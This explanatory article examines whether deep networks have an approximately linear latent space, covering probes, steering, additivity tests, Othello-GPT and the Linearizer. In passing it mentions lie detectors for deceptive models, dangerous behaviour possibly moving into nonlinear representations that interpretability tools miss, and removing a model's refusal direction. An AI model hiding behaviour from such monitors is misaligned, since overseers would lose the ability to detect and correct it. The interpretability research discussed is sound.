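# The encoder-latent-decoder view of deep networks: does an approximately linear latent space explain what they do?

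## What does the encoder-latent-decoder view claim?

The encoder-latent-decoder view is a conjecture about how deep neural networks work, including those behind today's image generators and language models. It holds that a network consists of two nonlinear halves with a simple latent space between them. The first half, the encoder, turns an input such as a photograph or a sentence into a list of numbers, and the second half, the decoder, turns that list into an output. Ordinary vector arithmetic on these lists supposedly gives sensible results. For example, adding the numbers for "wearing sunglasses" to the numbers for a face would make the decoder produce the same face in sunglasses.

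The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued for this view in an April 2023 blog post, *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, and gave it the encoder-and-decoder form in a reply to readers. The idea overlaps with the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent meaningful properties as directions in a space. The term "linear representation hypothesis" was rare when Millidge wrote. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used it in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

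### Layers, activations and features

A deep network is a chain of layers. A typical layer takes in a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. It multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The network's vector at a given layer for a given input is called an activation. In a large language model, an activation can have thousands of entries, so researchers picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

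Most language models are transformers, an architecture in which text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words) and each token position carries a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back. After layer L the stream therefore holds

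h(L) = h(0) + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer L,

where h(0) is the vector that the model first assigns to the token. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the last activation into a score for every token that could come next.

A feature is a property of the input or output that an activation represents, such as the sentiment of a review or the presence of glasses in a picture. If the linear representation hypothesis holds for a feature, the feature has a direction: a vector in the space of activations whose coefficient tracks how strongly the feature is present. (The strong form of the hypothesis says this of all features, the weak form of some.)

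Researchers look for such directions with two basic tools, linear probes and steering. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression fitted to activations to read a feature from them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) describes an early example from 2016, in which Alain and Bengio fitted linear classifiers to the activations of vision models and found that properties like the presence of a cat or a dog became easier to extract in deeper layers. In steering, the researcher adds a vector to the activations while the network runs and checks whether the output changes as expected. A successful probe shows that the activations contain a feature in a readable form, which in Millidge's view is evidence about the encoder. Successful steering shows that the rest of the network responds to the feature, which is evidence about the decoder. Lee and colleagues call these forming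 and using a representation, and warn that the literature often conflates them.

### The claim

A map f is linear if it satisfies two equations for all inputs a and b and every number k:

f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b)
f(ka) = k f(a)

The first is additivity and the second is scaling. Multiplication by a matrix satisfies both, but the ReLU is not additive. Applying it to 3 and −3 separately and adding the results gives 3, while applying it to their sum gives 0. Networks need a nonlinearity like this because a product of matrices is another matrix, so a hundred linear layers could do no more than one. Millidge grants this in a footnote, calling a wholly linear network a "glorified (and expensive) linear regression".

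The post, labelled "pretty speculative", calls the representations of networks "(almost) completely secretly linear inside" but is vague about what is linear. When several readers asked, Millidge answered with a picture that he called oversimplified. One nonlinear function maps the input to a latent vector, z = f(x), and another maps the latent vector to the output, y = g(z). The hypothesis concerns only z. If one takes weighted sums of latent vectors or scales single directions, g will decode the result into an output that shows the corresponding sum or scaling of "natural" semantic features.

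Here f is the encoder and g is the decoder, even if the network is not an autoencoder (a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it). A classifier or a language model also has an encoder and a decoder in this sense, provided there is a suitable place to cut it into f and g.

"The latent space is linear" means that adding and scaling latent vectors gives meaningful results. The wording is odd because vectors of any fixed length can be added and scaled, whether or not the results mean anything. The claim doesn't require the outputs themselves to add up. One of Millidge's readers pointed out that averaging two photographs pixel by pixel gives two faint, overlaid pictures rather than one picture containing two objects. Another reader wondered in reply whether adding the latent vectors of two objects in a generative model would yield an image containing both. Millidge replied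 that this was precisely the linearity he meant.

*Learning Linearity in Audio Consistency Autoencoders via Implicit Regularization* (2025) describes an audio autoencoder built to have a stricter property. Its decoder approximately obeys both equations above, so the sum of two latent vectors decodes to roughly the sum of the two waveforms. This suits audio because the waveforms of two sounds add when both play at once. During training, the developers scaled and added latent vectors and made the decoder recover the matching audio. Millidge's conjecture is weaker in that it concerns features rather than waveforms or pixels, but bolder in that he expects linearity in networks that nobody trained to have it.

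### What the view does not say

The view is easy to confuse with the claim that a network's whole input-output map is nearly linear. One commenter read it that way and thought the matter could be settled in an afternoon. For an image classifier, with F(x) = g(f(x)) as the entire network, the test would compare the size of F(kx) − k F(x) over many images x, and of F(x + y) − F(x) − F(y) over many pairs, with the usual distance between the outputs for unrelated images. If the network is almost linear, both differences should be very small. The commenter also called the evidence in the post "a big non sequitur" and the thesis fundamentally wrong.

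The test is a good check of whether the input-output mapping is linear, but Millidge does not claim that it is, and he replied that such linearity "is clearly false". With a nonlinear encoder in front, the latent-space view gives no reason to expect small differences, and a competent classifier should produce large ones. A photograph of a dog still shows one dog when its brightness is doubled, so its score for "dog" should stay roughly the same instead of doubling. A network can also satisfy half of the test for reasons unrelated to meaning. If its layers consist only of matrix multiplications and ReLUs, with no added constants, then F(kx) = k F(x) holds exactly for every positive k, whatever its weights are.

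Linearity in the weights is a separate property. A commenter illustrated it with the function a sin x + b cos y, which is linear in a and b but nonlinear in x and y. Very wide networks behave somewhat like this. Their weights move only small distances in training, and over those distances the output is close to a linear function of the weights but remains a nonlinear function of the input. Training such a network amounts to fitting the coefficients of a fixed set of nonlinear functions. This does not determine whether sunglasses have a direction in some middle layer. A network could have either property without the other, though Millidge thinks that the near-linearity of the latent space shows up in both weights and activations.

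The sum h(L) above does not prove that a transformer's latent space is linear, although Elhage and colleagues write that the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure". John Hewitt, in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, asks what the stream is supposed to be linear with respect to. Suppose that someone adds a vector v to the stream at layer 10. If the stream were linear across layers, we could predict its value at layer 20 as the old value plus v, or at least plus some simple function of v. But layers 11 to 20 recompute their outputs from a changed input, through nonlinear functions, so the old terms of the sum no longer apply. Hewitt notes that even a network without a residual stream is a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with weight one on the latest layer and zero on the rest. He leaves the linear representation hypothesis open, but argues that steering and similar methods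 need experimental support because the architecture does not guarantee that they work.

### The evidence Millidge offered

Millidge listed seventeen observations, which he called circumstantial. They fall into five kinds of very unequal relevance.

The example closest to the claim comes from older image generators (variational autoencoders and generative adversarial networks), which produce a picture from a latent vector. In a model trained on photographs of celebrities, researchers found latent directions for features such as sunglasses and long hair, and moving along them produced recognisable pictures. The decoder is an actual, separate part of these systems, and researchers did arithmetic on the latent vectors and looked at the pictures it produced.

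A larger group of evidence concerns reading representations. Linear probes give "a fair amount of signal", and a method by Collin Burns finds a direction for truth without labelled examples. The logit lens also works: it applies a language model's unembedding to an activation from a middle layer to see which tokens already score highly. Millidge also cites the directions found by decomposing weight matrices, the tolerable success of linear methods in neuroscience, and the fact that people keep coming across linear representations. (He lists his evidence without grouping it.) Most of this is evidence about encoders, because a feature can be readable in an activation even if the later layers don't use it.

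We can learn more about the decoder from editing and erasure. A method called ROME changes a fact stored in a language model by making a very simple, rank-one change to a weight matrix. Millidge interprets this as emphasising one direction. Other methods remove a concept by deleting a linear subspace, or control a model with the difference between two sets of activations or weights.

Six of the seventeen items are about adding or averaging the weights of whole models. For instance, users of the image generator Stable Diffusion merge models by taking weighted sums, and the average of several snapshots from one training run can perform better than any of them. None of the six involves arithmetic on activations, so each needs a further argument to connect it to the latent space.

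A linear transformation can often map one model's representations to another's, even from images to text. This suggests that separately trained encoders learn spaces that differ by little more than a change of coordinates, though it does not show that the directions in those spaces are meaningful.

The list has few measurements. Things work "pretty well" or "about how you would expect", but the list includes no count of the cases where they don't. Almost everything on it would also be true if some features had directions and many others had none.

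### What he hoped for, and what readers replied

The view is attractive because, if features are directions, elementary linear algebra is enough to measure how much of each feature the network assigns to an input, and to amplify, remove or mix features. Millidge mentions internal lie detectors, which would show whether a model is being truthful or deceptive. He calls near-linear representations the best case for both understanding and controlling networks, and he complains that people who work on AI safety treat networks as "giant inscrutable matrices" to fight against instead of exploiting this near-linearity. He concedes one obstacle, superposition, in which a network stores more features than a space has dimensions, along directions that are not quite perpendicular. Superposition hinders a full account of the network's mechanism, but he thinks it matters less for someone who only wants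 to find a useful direction by optimisation.

In the comments, he said that networks are probably "90% linear" in their feature representations, an estimate he called "completely uncalibrated", and that getting 90% of the way would be massive progress. He did not say what the 90% measures. It could be the share of features that have a direction, or the share of the network's behaviour that those directions account for. These shares could be very different, and the hopes about control depend on the second.

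Some commenters replied with counter-evidence. One cited work on concept erasure in which researchers used nonlinear kernel methods to delete a concept from activations, but other kernels could still recover it. If the concept had lain along a single direction, deleting that direction would have removed the concept completely. The same commenter cited a finding that language models can settle into disconnected solutions that classify by different mechanisms, which is evidence against the idea that weights can easily be averaged. Millidge suspected that the solutions would prove to be connected after accounting for the networks' symmetries, but said he had not yet read the paper.

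Another reader accepted much of this view and found in experiments that two dimensions captured a lot of how a model represents gender. But the best direction for a concept seemed to turn by a small angle at each layer, so that the best directions fifteen layers apart had a cosine similarity below 0.5 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). If that is typical, a language model has a series of slightly different latent spaces rather than a single one. A third commenter speculated that networks are almost linear on familiar kinds of data but strongly nonlinear on unfamiliar kinds. If so, the lie detector might be less reliable in unfamiliar situations, where people would most want to rely on it.

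The objection that seems hardest to answer from the list alone is that machine-learning researchers may see linear structure everywhere because linear algebra is the tool they know best. The reader who raised it also found it suspicious that, with so many people so well equipped to find conclusive evidence, none had turned up. Millidge had already said that his view would fail in a similar case, if people can only recognise linear features and miss the rest. He added that if developers trained models against interpretability tools, dangerous behaviour might move into nonlinear representations where the tools would miss it. The objection considerably weakens the evidence from repeated findings of linear representations, since the people who find them are mostly searching with linear probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), rates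 the linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and not as a universal law.

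## What would show that a latent space is linear?

Millidge's estimate that networks are "90% linear" is hard to check, partly because "linear" can mean several things, some much easier to satisfy than others. Suppose we want to know whether a feature, such as the colour of an object in a picture, is linear in the latent vector z = f(x) that an encoder f passes to a decoder g. We could run at least five tests, and a network can pass some and fail the rest.

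### From separability to correct decoding

The weakest test is linear separability. If every object is either red or blue, colour passes when there are a vector w and a number b such that

w · z + b > 0 for every blue object, and
w · z + b ≤ 0 for every red one.

The dot product w · z multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Fitting a linear probe means searching for a flat boundary with all the blue objects on one side and all the red ones on the other. In a space with many dimensions, such a boundary can easily exist by chance. In 512 dimensions, a flat boundary can reproduce any labelling of 513 points, unless the points lie in some special arrangement. A probe's accuracy therefore means little until the researcher has tested the probe on new examples.

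Stricter tests use counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of inputs x₀ and x₁ that differ in one feature and agree in all others, such as a red circle and a blue circle. The feature has a constant direction if

f(x₁) − f(x₀) = αv, with α > 0,

where v is the same for every pair but α can vary. It has a constant displacement if α doesn't vary either:

f(x₁) − f(x₀) = v.

If a latent space is linear, changing red to blue adds the same displacement to the latent vector for a square as for a circle. This property is called additivity. Adding the displacements for "blue" and "square" to the latent vector of a red circle gives exactly the latent vector of a blue square.

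Some features come in degrees, and for these we can also test scaling. If s is the strength of the feature in the input xₛ, then

f(xₛ) = f(x₀) + sv.

The tests so far involve only the encoder. The last one brings in the decoder:

g(f(x₀) + v) ≈ g(f(x₁)).

Adding the "blue" vector to the latent vector of a red circle should make the decoder produce the same output as it would for a blue circle.

The order from weak to strong is only approximate. Suppose colour and size both move points along the same line, with small red objects at 0, small blue ones at 1, large red ones at 5 and large blue ones at 6. The colour displacement is always 1, but no single boundary separates red from blue.

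### Four points in a plane

These tests can give very different results, as a small example shows. Suppose an encoder places a red circle at (0, 0), a blue circle at (1, 0), a red square at (0, 1) and a blue square at (1.8, 1.4). A vertical line at 0.5 separates the colours and a horizontal line at 0.5 separates the shapes, so linear probes for both features would be perfectly accurate. Turning the circle blue moves it by (1, 0), and turning the square blue moves it by (1.8, 0.4). These displacements have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so colour seems to have a nearly constant direction.

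Additivity still fails. It predicts (1, 1) for the blue square, which is 0.89 away from the true position, almost the length of the displacement from the red circle to the blue one. The cosine did not reveal this error because it does not depend on length, and the colour displacement is 1.84 long for squares but 1 for circles.

Whether this error matters depends on the decoder g. If g's output depends only on whether each coordinate is above 0.5, g will turn (1, 1) into a blue square and the output won't show the error. But if g draws a deeper blue for a larger first coordinate, the predicted point will give a blue only a little over half as deep as the correct one.

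A perfect linear readout would not show that a latent space is additive. If we move the blue square to (1, 1) and give every point a third coordinate, which is 5 for the blue square and 0 for the others, the first coordinate gives the colour exactly and the second gives the shape exactly. But the sum of the two displacements misses the blue square by 5.

Since Millidge's conjecture is about decoding weighted sums of latent vectors, it needs additivity, scaling and correct decoding, and neither separable features nor nearly parallel displacements are enough. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah arrived at a similar standard in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He counts a representation as linear if it has two properties, "Composition as Addition" and "Intensity as Scaling", and he is unsure whether to add a third, that a linear function can approximately recover the intensity of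 a feature. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) puts the hypothesis in the same additive form, with each activation a weighted sum of feature vectors:

z = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + c₃v₃ + …

Olah separates the claim that features add and scale from the claim that every feature is a single direction, because a feature that occupies several dimensions could still add and scale properly. He considers addition and scaling the much deeper property. If they fail, he writes, "it's back to the drawing board" for questions such as how to think about a network's weights.

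### Some features or all of them

Each of these tests applies to one feature at a time, so they leave open how many features have to pass. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, introduced the distinction between the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, which covers "some or many" features, and the strong form, which covers all or the vast majority. He considered the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative.

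Smith warned mainly against inferring the strong form from the weak one. Researchers have found many directions for simple features of the input, but they were looking for such features with tools suited to finding them, so the examples may not be typical of how a network handles information. In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title. He also conceded that the evidence he had in mind for the weak form showed mainly that more than zero things have a linear direction.

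A single good counterexample refutes a strict version of the strong form, and *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) offers the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. The weak form is almost impossible to refute because, as Lee and colleagues point out, it covers only "some" features, and a defender can always reply that the failed feature wasn't one of them. Millidge's view, which is between the two, would survive a few counterexamples but would be of little use if the features that add and scale were only a small part of what a network represents.

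### Word pairs and the last layer

The most influential attempt to make the hypothesis precise is *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023). It distinguishes three meanings of "linear representation". In the subspace form, all counterfactual pairs for a feature differ along one common direction. In the measurement form, a linear probe can read the feature. In the intervention form, adding a vector changes that feature and leaves others alone. The paper proves that the three forms are connected at the last layer of a language model.

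The proof starts from how such a model chooses its next token. If z is the final activation and u(y) is the unembedding's vector for the token y, the probability of y is proportional to exp(z · u(y)). For "queen" and "king", this means that

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = z · u(queen) − z · u(king) = z · (u(queen) − u(king)).

Suppose that the subspace form holds, so that u(queen) − u(king), u(woman) − u(man) and all similar differences are positive multiples of one vector d. The log-odds of the feminine word over the masculine one then equal α(z · d), where α is the multiple for that pair. So d works as a probe that predicts which of the two words will come next, for every such pair.

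To steer, we add a vector v to z. This changes the log-odds by α(v · d), so v · d should be positive. To keep other features the same, such as French versus English, v must also be orthogonal to each of their directions. The gender direction d may not be orthogonal to them, so a steering vector for gender may have to point in a different direction from d.

Park and colleagues connect d and v through a "causal inner product". An inner product is a rule for measuring lengths and angles, and the ordinary dot product is one of many. They choose a rule that makes two features perpendicular whenever they can vary independently. Gender and language can, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian cannot. Under some assumptions, the inverse of the covariance matrix of all the token vectors gives such a rule, and multiplying d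 by this inverse produces the steering vector v. They acknowledge that the choice is not unique, since their conditions leave as many free parameters as the space has dimensions, and they set these to the simplest values.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tests its theory on 27 features in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words that vary only in that feature aligned with the feature's average direction much better than the differences between random words did. The average excluded the pair being tested. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. The direction from French to Spanish also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, while the gender direction did not. In one steering example, the model initially continued "Long live the" with "king". Adding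 enough of the gender vector made "queen" the most likely word and moved "king" out of the top five.

These results are good evidence of constant direction and correct steering for simple features of words. The alignment test provides little evidence of additivity, because it allows the length of the displacement to vary from pair to pair, as in the four-point example. The near-perpendicular directions are also weaker evidence than they seem. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* challenges the conclusions drawn from them. Lee and colleagues cite findings that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway, and that rescaling by the covariance can make feature directions nearly perpendicular even when the features are not independent.

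The method also depends on finding suitable pairs. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) argues that a concept like truthfulness has no pair of tokens, and that a single pair can match several concepts at once. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to features without a natural opposite, such as whether a word refers to an animal. But the proofs still apply only to the last layer, where the remaining decoder is one matrix and a formula for turning scores into probabilities. Millidge's decoder is a long nonlinear function, so the algebra doesn't guarantee that steering will work there.

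### Probes and steering vectors

Outside that theory, researchers often use a probe as a steering vector, or measure the angle between the two. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that this confuses two different mathematical objects. A steering vector is a displacement and belongs to the same space as the activations. A probe is a function that turns an activation into a number, and belongs to the dual space. The difference is easy to overlook because computers store both as lists of numbers of the same length.

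Steering vectors and probes transform differently when we change coordinates. Suppose we multiply every activation z by an invertible matrix A and adjust the following weights to undo the change, so that the network still computes the same function. The steering vector v must then become Av, but the probe w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same reading as before. For example, if A doubles the first coordinate and v and w are both (1, 1), then v becomes (2, 1) and w becomes (0.5, 1). Their cosine similarity drops from 1 to 0.8, although the network's behavior hasn't changed.

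Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for converting probes into steering vectors is consistent with every such change of coordinates, except the rule that turns every probe into zero. Park and colleagues therefore needed an inner product to do the conversion. An inner product supplies a rule, but that rule is consistent only with changes of coordinates that preserve lengths and angles.

The cosine of 0.98 in the four-point example has the same problem. It falls to 0.41 if we multiply the second coordinate by ten. Displacements that are exactly parallel or exactly additive stay so in any coordinates, but whether displacements are almost parallel depends on the coordinates we use.

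This problem is more serious in some parts of a network than in others. A transformer's attention layers compare pairs of vectors, called queries and keys, to decide how much one token position draws on another. In the standard design, we can multiply the keys by any invertible matrix and the queries by a compensating one without changing the network's output. Doing so can change the angles between keys, so the function the network computes does not determine those angles. This particular change leaves the residual stream unaltered, so it gives no reason to distrust angles there.

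Yao and colleagues find the confusion in well-known work, including a study by Arditi and colleagues, who computed one vector for a language model's tendency to refuse requests. In one experiment, they added the vector at full length to the model's activations. In another, they removed the vector's direction from the activations, which doesn't depend on its length. Both experiments succeeded, and Arditi and colleagues counted both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues don't dispute the experiments, but they say the conclusion drawn from both is stronger than either establishes.

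One objection is that a trained network has particular weights, so its geometry is a fact about that network even if other weights would compute the same function. The paper accepts this but argues that the geometry must recur across training runs before anyone can generalise from it. This seems right, but a practical test is still possible in a single network. If someone adds a probe's weights to the activations and the output changes as predicted, treating the latent space as linear has worked as a shortcut in that network.

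### What a testable claim has to state

Lee and colleagues conclude that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question. They propose that anyone making such a claim should state the model, layer, feature and dataset, and whether the claim is about forming a representation or using it. In their sense, a feature is linearly represented if some linear function of the activation predicts it with an average error on the dataset of at most ε, a tolerance stated in the claim. The network uses the representation if a specified intervention on it changes the output the way a change in the feature should.

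Word analogies show why the dataset matters. Before today's language models, researchers gave each word a single fixed vector and tested whether analogies worked as arithmetic. To complete "man is to woman as king is to …", they computed

vector(woman) − vector(man) + vector(king)

and looked for the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. This is a test of constant displacement with some tolerance, because the answer has to be closer than any other word but does not have to match exactly. According to Lee and colleagues, the word vectors called GloVe, from 2014, reportedly scored 75% on such tests but under 30% on a larger benchmark called BATS, published two years later. The vectors didn't get worse in the meantime. The larger benchmark tested other relations, and fewer of them worked as arithmetic.

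Park and colleagues took 22 of their 27 features from BATS, and almost all of them passed. The models are different, but lining up better than random pairs is also a much easier test than landing closest to the correct word.

The definition of the feature can matter just as much. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on sequences of legal Othello moves without being given the rules or the board. Nonlinear probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, but linear probes did poorly. The representation therefore seemed clearly nonlinear.

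Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then changed the labels from black, white and empty to "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes were 62 to 75% accurate with the old labels, depending on the layer, but reached 99% with the new ones by layer 4 of the 8-layer model. Probes on an untrained network reached only about 35%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same pattern, even in a single-layer version of the model.

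The labels "black or white" and "mine or yours" contain the same information once we know whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is mine and black is to move, or if it is yours and white is to move. Whether a disc is black is therefore an "exclusive or" of two simpler features, whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Exclusive or is the standard example of a function whose two outcomes no flat boundary can separate.

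Nanda and colleagues changed the feature after a failed test, which is the kind of move that makes the weak form unfalsifiable, but they also made a new prediction that could have failed. They added the probe's directions to the residual stream at every layer to turn one player's disc into the other's, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the average number of errors was 2.72 without the intervention and 0.10 with it. An earlier, more complicated method that edited the activations using a nonlinear probe averaged 0.12. Yao and colleagues warn about using a probe's direction as a steering vector, but it worked here. The experiment established correct decoding for changes to single squares in one small model. It did not test whether changes to several squares add up or whether half the vector has half the effect.

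Millidge's conjecture would be testable in the form Lee and colleagues propose, provided it includes all three properties it needs. For a face generator, the claim would specify the model, the latent vector, the features "sunglasses" and "long hair", and a set of faces. It would predict that adding both feature vectors to a face's latent vector gives the same person with both features in at least a stated share of cases, and that features that come in degrees, such as hair length, change in proportion to the amount added. The first half of Lee and colleagues' definition is too weak for this, since a good probe satisfies it even if additivity fails, so the claim has to be about what the model uses. For a classifier or a language model, the claim would also have to specify the layer, because the encoder-latent-decoder view doesn't specify one.

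## Could any network be described this way?

As Millidge states it, his view requires only a nonlinear function into a nearly linear latent space and another nonlinear function out of it. If we can choose the two functions freely, almost anything fits this description, and we would learn nothing about deep networks in particular from it.

### Making a function linear

Take f(x) = x³ on the positive numbers. It isn't linear, because f(2 + 5) = 343 while f(2) + f(5) = 133. But taking logarithms gives

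log f(x) = 3 log x.

With the logarithm as encoder and the exponential function as decoder, the only thing that happens in between is multiplication by 3.

We can get the same result by leaving the numbers alone and changing what "adding" means. Let the new sum of two positive numbers be whatever we get by taking their logarithms, adding those, and undoing the logarithm:

2 ⊕ 5 = exp(log 2 + log 5) = 10.

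The cube function respects this sum, since f(2 ⊕ 5) = f(10) = 1000 and f(2) ⊕ f(5) = 8 × 125 = 1000. To scale x by k in the matching way, we raise x to the power k. "Doubling" 10 then gives 100, and f(100) = 1,000,000, which is 1000 "doubled". So the cube function satisfies both equations for a linear map, and all we did was write multiplication as addition. Mathematicians call this transport of structure, which means using an invertible function to carry the addition and scaling of one space over to another.

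### A network that is linear by construction

Berman, Hallak and Shocher (2025), in *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?*, turned the trick into an architecture, the Linearizer. It has the form

f(x) = g_y⁻¹(A g_x(x)),

where A is a matrix and g_x and g_y are invertible neural networks. Training adjusts all three together. The new operations on inputs are

a ⊕ b = g_x⁻¹(g_x(a) + g_x(b))
k ⊙ a = g_x⁻¹(k g_x(a)),

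and the operations on outputs are the same with g_y in place of g_x. The proof that f is linear takes one line:

f(a ⊕ b) = g_y⁻¹(A(g_x(a) + g_x(b))) = g_y⁻¹(A g_x(a) + A g_x(b)) = f(a) ⊕ f(b).

The last step holds because g_y(f(a)) = A g_x(a), and scaling works the same way. The proof doesn't depend on what the inputs are or what the network has learned about them.

Berman and colleagues also prove that a Linearizer can fit any finite dataset as closely as we like, provided the inputs have at least two dimensions. Such a fit need not reflect what the data mean. In the proof, they number the training examples and choose a g_x that sends example 1 to (1, 0, 0, …), example 2 to (2, 0, 0, …) and so on. A keeps the first coordinate, and g_y⁻¹ sends each result to the correct output. In this latent space, the sum of examples 2 and 3 is example 5, whatever the three examples depict.

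A Linearizer cannot represent some functions exactly. The inputs that it maps to the zero of the output space correspond to the null space of A, the set of vectors that A turns into zero. A null space is a linear subspace, so it contains either one point or infinitely many. A Linearizer therefore cannot send exactly three inputs to zero and a fourth to something else. The same holds for every other output, because the inputs that produce it correspond to a shifted copy of the null space. Squaring on the real line breaks this rule, since one number has the square 0 and two have the square 4. A finite dataset can't reveal this limit, because the extra zeros can lie between the data points.

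We may also learn very little from the matrix in the middle. When g_x and g_y are independent, they can absorb almost all of A, leaving a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones. The linear part then determines only how many dimensions are kept. Berman and colleagues point out that A matters more when the input and output networks have to be the same, because g can then no longer absorb a change on one side without undoing it on the other.

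Their image generator has this restriction. It uses flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a picture through many small steps, with a network predicting the direction of each step. If every step uses the same g, a step of size Δt at time t multiplies the latent vector by the matrix I + Δt A_t, where I is the identity matrix. A hundred steps multiply it by a hundred matrices, and the product of these is a single matrix B. After training, the developers compute B once and generate each picture in one step:

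picture = g⁻¹(B g(noise)).

Berman and colleagues tested this on small images of handwritten digits and celebrity faces. The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. The generator scored 405 with one ordinary step, 152 with ten and 127 with a hundred. Collapsing a hundred steps into one matrix gave 131, and collapsing a thousand gave 123, so the shortcut loses almost no quality compared with the same model's slow procedure. The lay summary of *Who Said Neural Networks Aren't Linear?* on the ICML conference website describes a one-step generator "with no quality loss", which is true only relative to that slow procedure. Berman and colleagues concede that their FID is not yet competitive with the best systems, and they present the applications as proofs of concept. They also warn that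 invertible networks are harder to train than ordinary ones, and leave open exactly which functions a Linearizer can express.

The Linearizer also classifies images reasonably well. On a test of 40 attributes of celebrity faces, such as eyeglasses and blond hair, it was 87.6% accurate, compared with 86.1% for a standard image classifier. This doesn't support Millidge's conjecture, which is about networks that weren't designed to be linear. If anything, it makes the conjecture harder to interpret, because a network can be perfectly linear in suitable coordinates without any direction in those coordinates representing an attribute such as eyeglasses.

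### When the coordinates have to stay the same

Koopman theory, an approach to systems that change over time, has a similar aim but less freedom. It looks for quantities z, computed from the state of a system, that change linearly even if the state doesn't:

z(t + 1) = K z(t), for a fixed matrix K.

For example, if each step squares a positive number x, it doubles the logarithm of x. We have to compute z in the same way before and after every step, because if we could choose new coordinates each time, any invertible process would be linear.

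With this restriction, some systems have no suitable finite set of coordinates. Imagine a ball on a track with two valleys and a hill between them, and so much friction that it never overshoots. Its motion can be described by dx/dt = x − x³, which has resting points at the valleys, −1 and 1, and at the hilltop, 0. The ball can start close to the hilltop and roll into the valley at 1. Suppose that a finite list of continuous coordinates made its motion linear. They would stay bounded along the whole path, both forward and backward in time. In a finite-dimensional linear system, a motion that stays bounded in both directions either oscillates forever or stands still. The ball settles down, so its coordinates can't oscillate and must be constant from the hilltop to the valley. The same argument applies to the other valley. The coordinates would therefore be equal at all three resting points,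 and we could not use them to tell which valley the ball is in.

Koopman theory avoids this problem by allowing infinitely many coordinates. Berman and colleagues explain that practical methods approximate these with a finite list. Koopman theory is more informative than the bare encoder-latent-decoder scheme because its stricter requirement can fail to hold, so a good finite approximation tells us something about the system.

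### Any algorithm in any network

The same freedom causes trouble when researchers try to find out which algorithm a trained network uses. In causal abstraction, a popular framework for this, they guess an algorithm with some intermediate variable and look for that variable in the activations. To test the guess, they run the network on two inputs, replace the supposed variable's value in one run with its value from the other, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

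To find the variable, researchers need a map from activations to new coordinates, one or more of which represent it. The map must be invertible so that they can return to ordinary activations after the swap. Most researchers allow only rotations or similar linear maps because they assume that the linear representation hypothesis holds. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps, so *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens without that assumption.

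They prove that, with arbitrary invertible maps, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, under four further conditions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

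The reason is much the same as for the Linearizer. If an activation still uniquely determines the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and return an activation that produces the right output. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The hypothetical algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose the final name. With a nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% in models of every size with random, untrained weights, though these models can't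 do the task at all. Even after full training, only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned it. In a separate test on a small untrained network, whose task was a yes-or-no question about which vectors are equal, interchange intervention accuracy was over 80% with the most complex map.

In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training along with the model's own performance, and came close to perfect only at the end. An eight-layer nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout, even though the model started to learn the task only around training step 3,000. Sutter and colleagues say this difference might incline one to favour the linear representation hypothesis, but that they can't turn the intuition into a formal argument. They also found that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the linear map may also have learned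 part of the task.

They call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, but if we allow any map, we will find variables that aren't there. We have no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

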